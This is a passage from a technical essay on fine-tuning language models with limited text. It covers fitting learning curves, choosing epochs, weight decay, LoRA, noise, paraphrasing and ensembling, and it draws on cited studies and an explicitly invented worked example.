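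In *Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models*, Feng and Frank (2026) trained small GPT-2-style models from scratch on transcripts of speech around young children. They used three draws with three seeds each, and the nested samples in each draw doubled in size from 25,000 to 3.2 million words. The whole corpus had only 4.67 million words, so any two of the largest samples shared about two-thirds of their text. Overlap like this makes results vary less between draws than they would between separate samples.

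Training for one epoch each on samples of 25, 50, 100 and 200 million tokens uses 375 million training tokens in total. At the speed of Heimersheim's runs, training GPT-2 Small on three draws at each size would take about four and a half hours with one epoch per run, or about 18 hours with four.

### Choosing steps and epochs for each size

Training on every sample for the same number of steps repeats the smaller samples more often, so their final losses may partly reflect overfitting. Training for the same number of epochs gives the larger samples more updates, so some of their advantage may come from longer training.

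Feng and Frank trained for 20 epochs at every size and kept the best checkpoint. When they compared other settings, training for 40 epochs with stronger dropout and weight decay did best in 14 of 20 cases, and their original settings never did best. They therefore treat their curves as describing one training recipe, which may not be the best at every size.

Taking the lowest held-out loss from a long enough run removes most of this problem. Fu and Zhan (2026), in *Scaling Laws For Data-Constrained Dense Retrieval*, tested this by fine-tuning BERT models to match search queries with relevant passages. Their sample sizes ranged from 5,000 to 320,000 query–passage pairs, doubling at each step, and every run in the main experiment continued past its lowest loss at a constant learning rate.

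One model was trained at five learning rates, the highest 16 times the lowest. At a given sample size, the lowest loss differed between these rates by only 0.021 on average, while increasing the sample from 5,000 to 320,000 pairs lowered it by about 0.65. So the lowest loss depended mostly on the amount of data. But doubling a web sample often lowers the loss by less than 0.021, so a researcher using web text should tune the learning rate first and then keep it fixed.

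The number of steps needed to reach the lowest loss grew as U^0.92, so 64 times as much data took about 46 times as many steps, which is about a quarter fewer epochs. Language models seem to behave similarly, so the epoch count from a pilot run is a good starting point for every data size.

A learning rate that is too low can make a curve look steeper than it is. In *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026), the researchers fitted a curve of this form to the first 120 billion training tokens of a 2-billion-parameter model trained from scratch and used it to predict the loss at 200 billion. The prediction was good at three learning rates but clearly worse at the lowest, where the model learned so slowly that the fitted curve didn't flatten when it should have.

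### An invented example

Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a model on four nested samples and gets these invented losses:

| Unique tokens | Lowest held-out loss | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 25M | 2.950 | – |
| 50M | 2.930 | 0.020 |
| 100M | 2.914 | 0.016 |
| 200M | 2.901 | 0.013 |

Each gain is about 0.8 times the previous one, which corresponds to b = 0.32. The next doubling, to 400 million tokens, should therefore bring about 0.010. The one after that should bring about 0.008, and so on. All the future gains add up to

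remaining gain = last gain × r / (1 − r)

where r is the ratio between successive gains, or 2^(−b). With r = 0.8, the remaining gain is four times the last gain, or about 0.05 nats, so the limit c is about 2.85.

A small gain from the last doubling of the data is therefore weak evidence that the curve has flattened. If the researcher stopped once a doubling gained no more than 0.02, 50 million tokens would be enough, but coming within 0.02 of the limit would take around 3.7 billion.

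The limit is also very sensitive to noise. The next table shows how an ordinary least-squares fit changes when the loss at 200 million tokens moves by 0.005 in either direction and the other losses stay the same.

| Loss at 200M | Predicted gain from the next doubling | Fitted limit | Remaining gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.896 | 0.016 | 2.6 | 0.3 |
| 2.901 | 0.010 | 2.85 | 0.05 |
| 2.906 | 0.006 | 2.89 | 0.02 |

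The prediction for the next doubling stays within a factor of three, while the remaining gain varies by a factor of 15. Differences of this size between runs are realistic. When Feng and Frank reran their standard set-up, the loss typically changed by less than 0.001, but it changed by more than 0.005 in 6 of 60 cases, with a maximum of 0.014.

If the losses at each size have a standard deviation of 0.005 across runs, a gain measured from one run at each size has a standard error of 0.007, which is more than half the gain from the last doubling. Nine runs at each size would reduce the standard error to 0.0024.

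Four points are also too few to check a curve with three constants, because if the researcher holds one out to test the prediction, the curve fits the other three exactly. Adding samples of 6.25 and 12.5 million tokens increases total training by only 5%. The researcher can then fit the curve without the largest sample and see how well it predicts that sample's loss.

### Learning curves in earlier fine-tuning studies

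Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, compared two ways of training a model to predict Python code. They trained some models from scratch on Python and fine-tuned others that they had first pretrained on English text. They then worked out how much additional Python a model of the same size would have needed, when trained from scratch, to match the fine-tuned model's loss. They called this amount the effective data transferred:

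data transferred = 19,000 × U^0.18 × N^0.38

In this formula, U is measured in characters and N excludes embedding parameters. For a 40-million-parameter model fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, the data transferred from pretraining was equivalent to roughly 1,000 times as much Python as the sample. But a sample ten times larger increases the data transferred by a factor of only 1.5, so pretraining replaces a smaller share of the text as the sample grows.

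Before collecting more expensive data, Hernandez and colleagues suggest fine-tuning on 1% and 10% of the existing sample to see how much the loss improves. This test can go wrong if training ends during the learning rate's warm-up, as it did in their own smallest runs, where the warm-up lasted 3,000 steps. The formula stopped fitting well for larger samples. With plenty of Python data, small pretrained models even did worse than small models trained from scratch. The limit c therefore depends on the pretrained model as well as the text.

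Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *When Scaling Meets LLM Finetuning*, measured learning curves for translation and summarisation, with models of 1 to 16 billion parameters and up to 25 million examples. They did three runs at each sample size, each on a different random subset, and kept the best checkpoint. They left the largest samples out of the fit to test its predictions. The simple curve fitted well at each model size.

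The exponent b depended on the fine-tuning method. When Zhang and colleagues trained all the parameters, b was 0.15 and 0.14 for two translation tasks and 0.087 for summarisation. With LoRA it was 0.081, 0.025 and 0.030 for the same tasks. A learning curve measured with LoRA can therefore badly underestimate how much extra text would help full fine-tuning.

Li, Liu and Xing (2025), in *Data Mixing Optimization for Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, combined this curve with effective data, so that examples from one domain could count partly towards another. They found exponents between 0.043 and 0.051 for Llama 3.2 3B, but these are doubtful because they estimated five constants for each domain from only five sample sizes. The fitted curves were still useful for choosing a mixture of domains, with losses on average 0.66% higher than the best from an exhaustive search.

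Small exponents make the limit almost impossible to estimate:

| Exponent b | Example | Remaining gain, as a multiple of the last gain | Text needed to halve the remaining gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | Invented example | 4 | 9 times as much |
| 0.21 | Fu and Zhan, search | 6 | 27 times |
| 0.15 | Zhang and colleagues, translation | 9 | 100 times |
| 0.087 | Zhang and colleagues, summarisation | 16 | 2,900 times |
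| 0.051 | Li, Liu and Xing, instructions | 28 | 800,000 times |

The exponent for OpenWebText2 is smaller still, at about 0.01.

*Selecting Large Language Model to Fine-tune via Rectified Scaling Law* (2024) reports that fine-tuning loss often falls slowly at first and follows a power law only once the sample is large enough. *LENSLLM* (2025) describes the same two phases. A fit to samples from the slow phase would underestimate the value of more data, which is mainly a risk with a few hundred or a few thousand examples. If the gains grow from one doubling to the next, the researcher should leave the smallest samples out of the fit and test larger ones.

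Feng and Frank set strict requirements for the fit before looking at their results, and none of their main curves met them. In one test, they left out each of the eight sample sizes in turn and predicted its loss from the others. At least seven predictions had to be within two standard deviations, but typically only zero to two were. For one set of models, a straight line against the logarithm of the sample size fitted better, and such a line never levels off.

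Fu and Zhan had more success. When they left out one sample size for all their models, the predicted losses were off by 2.8% on average and 9.4% at worst. That is accurate enough for search models, whose loss fell by about 13% with each doubling of the sample. In the invented web-text example, the last doubling lowers the loss by only 0.4%, so a 2.8% error would make the prediction useless.

A learning curve is most reliable within the range of sample sizes used to fit it, and Kotha and Liang used the curve behind their replay results only within that range. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) doesn't fit a curve. It reports the average score of a model fine-tuned on nested samples of 100 to 9,625 examples. The score rose from 20.2 with 1,000 examples to 22.8 with all 9,625 and had not levelled off. More examples would therefore probably help, but these results don't show how many the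 model needs.

### Predicting the sample size from 32 examples

A learning curve requires a large sample, which is a problem if people have to label every example. Je and Raffel tried to predict how much data a task needs from only 32 labelled examples, without fine-tuning on that task.

A task's data efficiency can be measured as the average height of its accuracy curve from 0 to 5,000 examples, with sample size on a logarithmic scale. Accuracy is rescaled so that 0 is the original model's accuracy and 1 is human level, or the best accuracy observed if that was higher. A data efficiency near 1 means that a few examples are enough.

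To predict this value, they had the model answer up to 2,500 unlabelled examples, then labelled 32 from the 10% it was least confident about. For each of the 32, they calculated the gradient, the direction in which training on that example would move the parameters. If the gradients point in similar directions, training on one example also helps with the others, and the task should need less data. They then predicted data efficiency from the median similarity, using a linear regression fitted to the other tasks.

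The predicted efficiency was off by 0.086 on average, compared with 0.124 to 0.133 for simpler measures such as the model's confidence. This still leaves a lot of uncertainty about the sample size. If the logarithmic scale runs from 1 to 5,000 examples, a task with a predicted efficiency of 0.70 needs about 780 examples to reach 90% of the possible improvement. An error of 0.086 in either direction would change that to about 325 or 1,340 examples.

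The prediction method saved more labelling when the target was modest. For a target of 70% of the possible improvement, labelling all 5,000 examples at once would produce an average of 3,860 more labels than needed, compared with 219 for the prediction method. For a target of 95%, the averages were 1,699 and 1,115. The prediction method typically required one extra training run, while enlarging the sample step by step wasted no labels but took three to five extra runs.

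It didn't work well for MMLU and MedMCQA, two broad collections of exam questions where the model stayed below about 75% of human accuracy even with 10,000 examples. The regression also has to be refitted for each new model. Web text needs no labels, so it is easier to train on a larger sample and measure the gain.

### Small trials with the wrong amount of repetition

Researchers often test a choice, such as a learning rate or a mixture of texts, in a small trial before the full run. The trial can give the wrong answer if it repeats the text a different number of times than the full run does. Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Repetition Mismatch*, using models trained from scratch. They mixed FineWeb with 117 million tokens of WikiText and looked for the mixture with the lowest loss on held-out WikiText.

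In the full run of 3.74 billion tokens, the best mixture for a 1.17-billion-parameter model was 85% FineWeb and 15% WikiText, which repeats WikiText about five times. A trial with one sixteenth of the training tokens but all of WikiText suggested using no FineWeb. Training only on WikiText meant about two epochs of it in the trial but would have meant 32 in the full run.

Zhou and colleagues fixed the problem by also cutting WikiText to one sixteenth of its size. This kept the number of epochs the same, because the training tokens and the unique tokens were both divided by 16. The error in the FineWeb share then fell from 0.85 to 0.10. The results were similar when they replaced WikiText with PubMed abstracts of medical papers.

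Matching the repetition raised the error from 0.25 to 0.55 for the smallest model, which has 30 million parameters. This model did best with about 24 repeats of WikiText in the full run, and a sixteenth of WikiText is about 7 million tokens, probably too few for it to learn from. Zhou and colleagues trained most configurations only once, but when they repeated ten of them with three seeds each, the loss changed by at most 0.0085.

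All of these models were trained from scratch, but the same arithmetic applies to fine-tuning. A researcher who plans four epochs over 200 million tokens should run the trial for four epochs over 25 million, not for half an epoch over the full sample. For a learning curve, the researcher should find the best number of epochs separately at each sample size, because it differs between samples.

### When the result is a finding about the model

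Sometimes the result is a finding about the fine-tuned model rather than a loss. For example, the researcher may find that a few components carry out a task, that one direction in the network's activations represents a concept, or that the model has started to refuse certain requests. A flat loss curve doesn't show that such a finding is stable, because models with almost the same loss can differ internally.

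The simplest test is to fine-tune on several samples that share no documents and repeat the whole analysis on each model. If the analysis itself uses text, for instance to find which components are active, that text should also differ each time. A few extra runs on the same sample with new seeds will show how much of the variation is unrelated to the choice of documents.

When the result is a number, such as a refusal rate, the researcher should report its mean and standard deviation over the samples. When the result is a list of model components, the overlap between the lists from different samples is more informative. For example, GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Two random lists of ten heads would share 0.7 heads on average, so an overlap of seven would be strong evidence that the analysis is not picking heads at random.

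For a yes-or-no finding, the number of samples limits how strong the conclusion can be. If the finding appears in five out of five samples, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. If it appears in ten out of ten, the rate could be as high as 26%.

Feng and Frank trained separate models on 100,000 words from each of 16 children's homes and tested them on grammar. Scores varied much less between children than between draws and seeds. Someone who trained only one model per child could easily have concluded that some homes provide better examples of grammar than others.

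A finding can also change direction with sample size. In another comparison, Feng and Frank trained models on artificial conversations, written either for two-year-olds only or for children aged two, five and ten. With 25,000 or 50,000 words, the models trained on mixed ages scored about 2.3 points higher on the grammar test. With 200,000 and 400,000 words they scored 1.5 and 2.2 points lower, and with 3.2 million words they scored 3.8 points higher. Some of the reversal may come from the way the test compares sentences of different lengths. Even so, an analysis is worth repeating at half the sample size as well as on separate samples.

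### When to stop, and what to report

For a loss, a reasonable rule is to keep doubling the sample until

last gain + 2 × its standard error < tolerance

This rule uses the measured gain instead of the fitted curve, and is slightly conservative because the next gain should be smaller than the last one. In the invented example, with a tolerance of 0.02 and three runs at each size, the left side is 0.013 + 0.008 = 0.021, so the result is still unclear. With nine runs at each size, it is 0.018, and the researcher can stop at 200 million tokens. The rule doesn't apply if the gains are still growing.

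The researcher can stop adding text when a finding about the model appears in every separate sample and the size of the effect varies by less than the tolerance. If the text runs out first, the paper should report the last gain and say that the sample was too small for that tolerance.

A paper that relies on a small sample should report:

- the tolerance, and whether the researcher set it before seeing the results;
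- the number of unique tokens at each size and the number of epochs at the best checkpoint;
- the learning rate and its schedule;
- the number of draws and seeds, and how much the draws overlap;
- the mean and standard deviation of the result at each size;
- the last gain and its standard error;
- for any fitted curve, its constants and its error on a sample size left out of the fit.

Most of this fits into a sentence or two. In the invented example, the paper could state that doubling the sample from 100 to 200 million tokens lowered held-out loss by 0.013 ± 0.002 nats over nine separate draws, which is within the tolerance of 0.02 nats.

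## Getting more from a sample that cannot grow

When a source has no more text, researchers can still change how the model trains on it. Nearly all the evidence on these methods comes from models trained from scratch, so a method that helped there may do nothing in fine-tuning. A few methods can also damage a pretrained model.

There is also little to gain with ordinary web text, because even ten times as much of it would barely lower the loss, according to the law from Bethune and colleagues. Someone fine-tuning GPT-2 on OpenWebText can reasonably stop after the free measures.

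Sometimes a sample is small only because a strict quality filter removed most of the source. In *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, Jha, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of a web corpus. One pass over the unfiltered text gave better results than 32 passes over the 2.4% that the filter kept. They expect a looser filter with less repetition to beat both.

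### Reshuffling and smaller batches

Reshuffling the sample before each epoch needs no extra data or training steps. Q Labs' *NanoGPT Slowrun* (2026) is a public contest to reach the lowest held-out loss with 100 million tokens of FineWeb. Reshuffling at every epoch lowered the loss of its 2.7-billion-parameter model, trained from scratch, from 3.402 to 3.376. This gain is probably not due to chance, since Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, measured a standard deviation of only 0.008 between repeated runs of a smaller model. It is also consistent with the small effect of reshuffling that Chai and Xiong measured.

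Smaller batches give the model more updates from the same text. Kim and colleagues tested them by further training a pretrained model, Llama 3.2 3B, on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text. This is the closest of their experiments to fine-tuning on a web sample.

| Training | Sequences per batch | Average accuracy on three maths tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 24.3% |
| One epoch | 512 | 30.6% |
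| One epoch | 64 | 34.5% |
| Four epochs | 64 | 35.8% |

The smaller batch helped about three times as much as the three extra epochs. Some of that gain may have come from the learning rate, which was 3 × 10^−5 in all three runs and may have been too low for the larger batch. With eight times as many updates, the model can also drift further from its pretrained state, so a researcher who reduces the batch size should check the loss on the pretraining text again.

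### Weight decay and dropout

Strong weight decay is the most effective single change for models trained from scratch on little text, but it didn't help in fine-tuning.

Kim and colleagues trained models with 150 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 200 million tokens of web text. With the usual weight decay of 0.1, the best loss was about 3.75, and the 1.4-billion-parameter model did worse than one with 600 million. They then tuned weight decay, learning rate and the number of epochs together for each model size. The best weight decay was 0.8 for the smallest model and 3.2, about 30 times the usual value, for the two largest. With this tuning, larger models always did better, and the largest matched what the usual settings would have achieved with 2.09 times as much text.

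Other groups training from scratch found similar results. At Q Labs, a 2.7-billion-parameter model beat a 1.4-billion-parameter one only with heavy weight decay. Lovelace and colleagues cut their repetition penalty by about 70% with a weight decay of 1.0.

A run with strong weight decay can look like a failure for most of training. In one comparison by Kim and colleagues, its loss fell much more slowly at first and dropped below the ordinary run's only near the end, so anyone comparing the two settings halfway through would have chosen the wrong one.

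When the same researchers continued training Llama, extra weight decay was "not helpful". Kotha and Liang also saw little difference in their fine-tuning experiments. The likely reason is that a pretrained model's parameters already contain what it has learnt, and weight decay shrinks them. With AdamW, a variant of Adam, each step multiplies the parameters by

1 − learning rate × weight decay

Eight epochs over 50 million tokens, in batches of 64 sequences of 4,096 tokens, take about 1,530 steps. With a cosine schedule, the average learning rate is about half the peak. The table shows how much of each original parameter would remain if weight decay were the only thing changing it.

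| Peak learning rate | Weight decay | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^−5 (fine-tuning) | 0.1 | 99.8% |
| 3 × 10^−5 | 3.2 | 93% |
| 10^−3 (training from scratch) | 0.1 | 93% |
| 10^−3 | 3.2 | 9% |

Copying both the learning rate and the weight decay from the largest models would erase most of the pretrained parameters, and the model would have to relearn them from 50 million tokens. Even at a fine-tuning learning rate, a weight decay of 3.2 shrinks them by 7%. A weight decay of 0.1 is a sensible default. Pulling the parameters towards their pretrained values instead of zero would avoid the problem.

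Dropout doesn't shrink the parameters, so it is safer to try. Q Labs found that a dropout rate of 0.1 improved models trained from scratch, even with strong weight decay, although it didn't log a separate figure for dropout's effect. A model pretrained without dropout may need part of a short run to adjust to it, so a pilot comparing rates of 0 and 0.1 is worthwhile.

### Mixture-of-experts models

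The choice of pretrained model also affects how well a small sample works. An ordinary, or dense, model uses all of its parameters for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router sends each token through only a few of many parallel blocks, called experts, so the model may have billions of parameters but use a small fraction of them for any one token.

Jha and colleagues compared dense and mixture-of-experts models trained from scratch, with 80 million to 1 billion active parameters and up to 8.5 billion in total. They kept the number of training tokens fixed and repeated progressively smaller samples to reach it. Eight passes did little damage to the smallest dense models, while mixture-of-experts models with the same number of active parameters began to degrade at four. The mixture-of-experts models still had lower loss at up to 16 passes, but the dense models were ahead at 32.

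The damage from repetition depended on total parameters. A dense model with 200 million parameters was about as sensitive to repetition as mixture-of-experts models with 80 million active parameters and 158 to 244 million in total. Total parameters are therefore the safer measure of model size in any formula that relates it to epochs.

A likely cause is that the router settles early in training, so each expert keeps training on the same small part of the sample. If a model has 64 experts and uses four per token, each expert gets an average of one sixteenth of the text, or about 3 million tokens from a sample of 50 million.

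Strong dropout helped a lot, and with enough of it, mixture-of-experts models beat dense ones even after more than 64 passes, but no method fully made up for the missing text. It isn't clear how far this applies to fine-tuning, where the router has already stabilized. A researcher with a small sample who can choose between similar dense and mixture-of-experts models should probably use the dense one, or at least run a separate pilot for the mixture-of-experts model.

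### Training fewer parameters

LoRA limits how much a model can change. For a weight matrix W with m rows and n columns, it leaves W fixed and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose product is added to it:

new W = W + B × A

B is an m × r matrix and A is an r × n matrix, so together they have r × (m + n) trainable parameters. The rank r is usually small. With a rank of 8 on the main weight matrices of every layer in GPT-2 Small, LoRA trains 1.18 million parameters, or about 1% of the model.

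LoRA's trainable parameters can hold at most 19 million bits at 16 bits each, which limits how much they can memorise. Encoding ordinary web text with GPT-2 Small takes about 4.5 bits per token, so the parameters could store at most 4.2 million tokens word for word, or 8% of a 50-million-token sample. In practice they would store far less. But even a small part of that capacity is enough for thousands of short passages, so using LoRA doesn't guarantee that the model won't reproduce a particular email or password.

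It doesn't make repetition harmless either, since Sheikh used LoRA in the experiment where repeated solutions left the model's maths skills fragile.

The same limit reduces what the model can learn from a good sample. This probably explains why Zhang and colleagues found flatter learning curves with LoRA than with full fine-tuning. The limit matters more for a large sample from a new domain than for a few million tokens of web text.

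LoRA offers some protection against forgetting, because removing the adapter (the added parameters) restores the original model exactly. The loss on pretraining text can still rise while the adapter is in use.

A cruder way to limit change is to freeze some layers, keeping their parameters fixed while training the rest as usual. In GPT-2 Small, freezing the embeddings and the lower six of the twelve layers leaves about 43 million parameters to train, a third of the model and still far more than LoRA trains. The lower layers are the natural choice because Eichin and colleagues traced most memorisation to them. However, they studied training from scratch, and a model with frozen lower layers might memorise the passages in its upper layers instead.

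Freezing weights or restricting them to low-rank changes does not suit every purpose. Removing layer normalisation, for example, requires the rest of the network to adjust, and either method could prevent that.

### Adding noise to the text

Another approach is to alter the text slightly each time the model sees it, so the model can't rely on memorizing exact sequences. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, tested several ways to do this. They trained a 150-million-parameter model from scratch on 75 million tokens of web text, usually for 100 epochs, and always measured the loss on unaltered text.

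| Change during training | Lowest held-out loss | Epoch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.015 | 16 |
| Replace 15% of input tokens with random ones | 3.841 | 28 |
| Replace 15% of input tokens with a blank marker | 3.910 | 28 |
| Reverse half of the sequences | 3.910 | 32 |
| Predict up to five tokens ahead, but usually the next one | 3.870 | 60 |
| Predict one to five tokens ahead, equally often | 4.016 | 32 |
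| Move the middle of half the sequences to the end | 3.947 | 16 |

Random replacement makes some of the input tokens wrong, but the model still has to predict the correct next token. The best combination used a low rate of replacement together with reversed sequences and prediction of tokens further ahead, and it reached a loss of 3.805. Chen and colleagues conclude that moving the middle of a text to the end brings essentially no benefit. The lowest loss with this method was 0.07 nats below the lowest loss with unaltered text, but overfitting began just as early.

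These gains may be smaller in a run with better settings. The experiments used a weight decay of 0.033, while Kim and colleagues found 0.8 best for a model of the same size trained on more text. Noise and weight decay both reduce overfitting, so a higher weight decay alone might have produced some of the same gains.

A second study found much less benefit when training stops at the lowest held-out loss. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data*, trained a 336-million-parameter model from scratch on 7.4 million tokens of Korean web text for about 22 epochs. Without replacement, the held-out loss was lowest after 4.4 epochs, at 4.91. Replacing 15% of the tokens moved the minimum to 5.3 epochs and lowered it to 4.85, but the 0.06 difference had a standard deviation of 0.08 over three seeds. By the end of training, both models had badly overfitted,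 and the loss was 0.93 nats lower with replacement than without it.

On Japanese web text, the minimum loss was 0.09 nats better with replacement, and this improvement was more reliable. On computer code, the average minimum was 0.06 nats worse with replacement, although that could be chance.

Shin and Kim explain the pattern with an artificial source in which each token depends only on the one before it. If that previous token may be wrong, the best prediction is a compromise between what normally follows it and how often each token appears overall. This makes the model less confident, which reduces accuracy from the start but helps only once the model is overconfident about text it has memorised.

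Replacement didn't stop the model from memorising text, and on the artificial source it increased the share of 50-token passages that the model could reproduce exactly. Removing the risky sequences is a better option for researchers worried about copying.

The two studies differ in model size, language and amount of text, and neither tested fine-tuning. A pretrained model already makes good use of context, and noise would disrupt that. Replacing 15% of tokens leaves only 20% of predictions with ten correct tokens immediately before them, compared with 60% when 5% are replaced. Training on reversed text or more distant predictions also requires new marker tokens and teaches the model new tasks, which could use up much of a short run. If noise is worth trying at all in fine-tuning, the mildest version is 5% replacement, alongside a control run.

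### Leaving more time between repeats

Repeating a passage should help more once the model has mostly forgotten it. Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Train Smarter, Not Longer*, measured how long forgetting takes by comparing a model's loss on text it had trained on earlier with its loss on new text. For a 100-million-parameter model trained from scratch on FineWeb, most of the difference disappeared after 1 to 5 billion further tokens. The forgetting curve looked the same whether the model had trained on 20 billion or 500 billion tokens.

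They then trained a model from scratch on 800 million tokens of maths problems and solutions, repeated in a fixed order with different amounts of FineWeb in between. Accuracy on a maths test rose and later fell in every mixture.

| FineWeb added per epoch | Total tokens per epoch | Accuracy peaked at about |
|---|---|---|
| 50M | 850M | 30 epochs |
| 150M | 950M | 125 epochs |
| 800M | 1.6B | 175 epochs |

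Adding still more FineWeb made little difference. The longer gap between repeats can't explain the whole effect, because even 50 million tokens of FineWeb, which made each epoch only 6% longer, improved accuracy greatly over the maths text alone. The variety of the added text must matter too. Jha and colleagues found that fresh web text reduced the harm from repeating academic papers but not from repeating code, so the added text may need to resemble the sample.

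The full version of this idea is impractical for a small fine-tuning sample. If the sample has 50 million tokens, a gap of 1 billion tokens between repeats would require 950 million tokens of other text in every epoch, which takes 20 times as much computation. Replay at ordinary rates lengthens the gap only a little.

A researcher can still use the measurement at the end of the first epoch, by scoring passages from 10, 50 and 100 steps earlier and comparing their loss with that of similar held-out text. If the loss is much lower on passages from the start of the epoch than on the held-out text, the model still remembers those passages when they are about to come up again. Zuo and colleagues don't yet have a method for turning this signal into a schedule.

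Their fixed order avoids the early returns that reshuffling causes, but the Slowrun result suggests that reshuffling is still the better default.

### Paraphrasing instead of repeating

A researcher can also use another language model to write several versions of each document, then train on a different version in each epoch. The facts stay the same while the wording changes, so the model being trained is less likely to memorise particular sentences.

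The best fine-tuning evidence for rewriting examples instead of repeating them comes from Sheikh's maths experiment, where writing a new solution to the same problem each time prevented the damage that repeated solutions caused. Those solutions were short and had a known result, so the experiment is weaker evidence for rewriting web pages. A paraphrased page may contain new errors, and it will usually sound like the model that wrote it, a style that isn't useful to learn if the goal is to predict original web text.

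Kim and colleagues found that a more basic kind of generated text was useful as an addition to the sample but a poor replacement for it. They trained a 300-million-parameter model on their 200 million tokens, had it generate new text without a prompt, and trained a fresh model of the same size on the output. The new model's loss was 4.07 with generated text alone and 3.44 when half of the training text was real, compared with 3.71 for the original model.

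Paraphrasing also takes a lot of computation. Writing three new versions of a 50-million-token sample with an 8-billion-parameter model takes about 16 times as much as training GPT-2 Small on the original for four epochs. A small trial should therefore come first, and the researcher can use 5 million tokens to compare four epochs over the original text with one epoch over the original plus three paraphrases of it. Both runs should have the same number of training tokens, and the held-out documents should be original text whose paraphrases are not in the training sample.

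### Averaging several models

If computation is cheap and text is scarce, the researcher can train several models on the same sample and combine their predictions. This is called ensembling. Kim and colleagues averaged the logarithms of the probabilities that K models gave each token, then rescaled the results to add up to 1. The loss of the combination is

ensemble loss = average loss of the K models − disagreement

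The disagreement term is never negative, and it is zero only when all the models make identical predictions. An ensemble is therefore never worse than its average member, and it helps most when the members make different mistakes. This also explains why large ensembles trained from scratch did best with twice as many epochs and half as much weight decay as was best for a single model. Each member overfitted more, but the members overfitted in different ways. *Scaling Theory for SlowRunning* gives a mathematical analysis of multi-epoch training in which ensembling and averaging over different data orders can also improve results.

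An ensemble of five 1.4-billion-parameter models trained on 200 million tokens performed as well as the usual settings would with 3.75 times as much text. The better-known figure of 5.17 times is an estimate for infinitely many, infinitely large models, so no one can reach it in practice.

Ensembling also worked on the pretrained Llama model. The next table continues the maths experiment, with each model trained for four epochs on 4 billion tokens. The last column shows the result of averaging the models' parameters instead of their predictions.

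| Number of models | Accuracy, averaged predictions | Accuracy, averaged parameters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.8% | – |
| 2 | 38.8% | 38.9% |
| 4 | 40.4% | 41.0% |
| 8 | 40.6% | 41.3% |

A single model trained on the full 73 billion tokens scored 39.2%. Kim and colleagues therefore report a 17.5-fold improvement in data efficiency, but the comparison favours the ensemble because the single model used the larger batch, which had done worse on the small sample. The ensemble's eight models also processed 128 billion training tokens in total, more than the 73 billion in the full dataset.

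For fine-tuning, averaging the parameters is more attractive because it did slightly better here and produces a single model that takes no more compute to run than the original. It works because all the models start from the same pretrained parameters and stay fairly close together. Models trained from scratch don't share a starting point, and averaging two of them gave an accuracy of 35% on general benchmarks, compared with 56% to 59% for single models.

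For GPT-2 Small, four runs of five epochs over 50 million tokens, each with a different data order, would take about four hours. Averaging them may reduce held-out loss very little on ordinary web text, so the researcher should compare the average with the best single run before using it.

### Distillation and q0

An ensemble of eight models takes eight times as much computation to run as one of its members. Distillation reduces the computation by training a single student model to imitate the ensemble. Kim and colleagues generated text with eight 300-million-parameter models, then trained a new model, the same size as each of them, from scratch on that text and the original sample. The student's loss was 3.36, compared with 3.32 for the ensemble and 3.57 for the best single model trained in the ordinary way. The student kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement, but training it took 33 billion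 tokens for a sample of 200 million tokens.

Mandal, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *q0*, found a way to get many models with less compute. They trained a 1.8-billion-parameter model from scratch on 100 million tokens of FineWeb and saved a copy every two epochs. They lowered the learning rate during each two-epoch cycle so that the model settled before they saved it. They then raised the rate again so that the next copy would be different. After the first eight cycles, they also trained each new copy to match the probabilities of the one before it. They used a small set of held-out text to set each copy's weight in the combined prediction.

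The baseline was an ensemble of eight models trained separately for 32 epochs each (256 in total), which reached a loss of 3.048. q0 matched that loss after about 56 epochs, or 67 when also limited to eight copies. After 256 epochs, q0's loss was 3.003, or 3.028 without the step in which each copy learns from the previous one.

The saving in computation is smaller than the saving in epochs. q0 passed text through ten of the model's layers five times throughout training, while the comparison models did so only in the second half. Training each copy to imitate the previous one adds more computation. By a rough count, each q0 epoch took about 1.7 times as much computation, so the 4.6-fold reduction in epochs reduces computation less than threefold. The final model is still an ensemble, because Mandal and colleagues did not distil it into a single model.

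The full recipe would be risky for a pretrained model. At the start of each cycle, it adds random noise to every parameter, initially with a standard deviation one quarter that of the surrounding parameters. It also uses a peak weight decay of 1.3 and repeatedly returns to a high learning rate. Each of these could destroy much of what the model learned in pretraining.

A simpler version for short runs is easier to adapt. Ordinary training for four epochs gave a loss of 3.365. Training normally for three epochs, then saving four copies of the model during the fourth and combining their predictions, gave 3.326. Training four separate models for one epoch each was far worse, at 3.687, because none of them had trained for long enough.

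The researcher could save four checkpoints during the last epoch of fine-tuning, while the learning rate is low, and average their parameters. This takes no extra training and produces a single model, but checkpoints from one short run may be too similar for their average to be much better than the last one.
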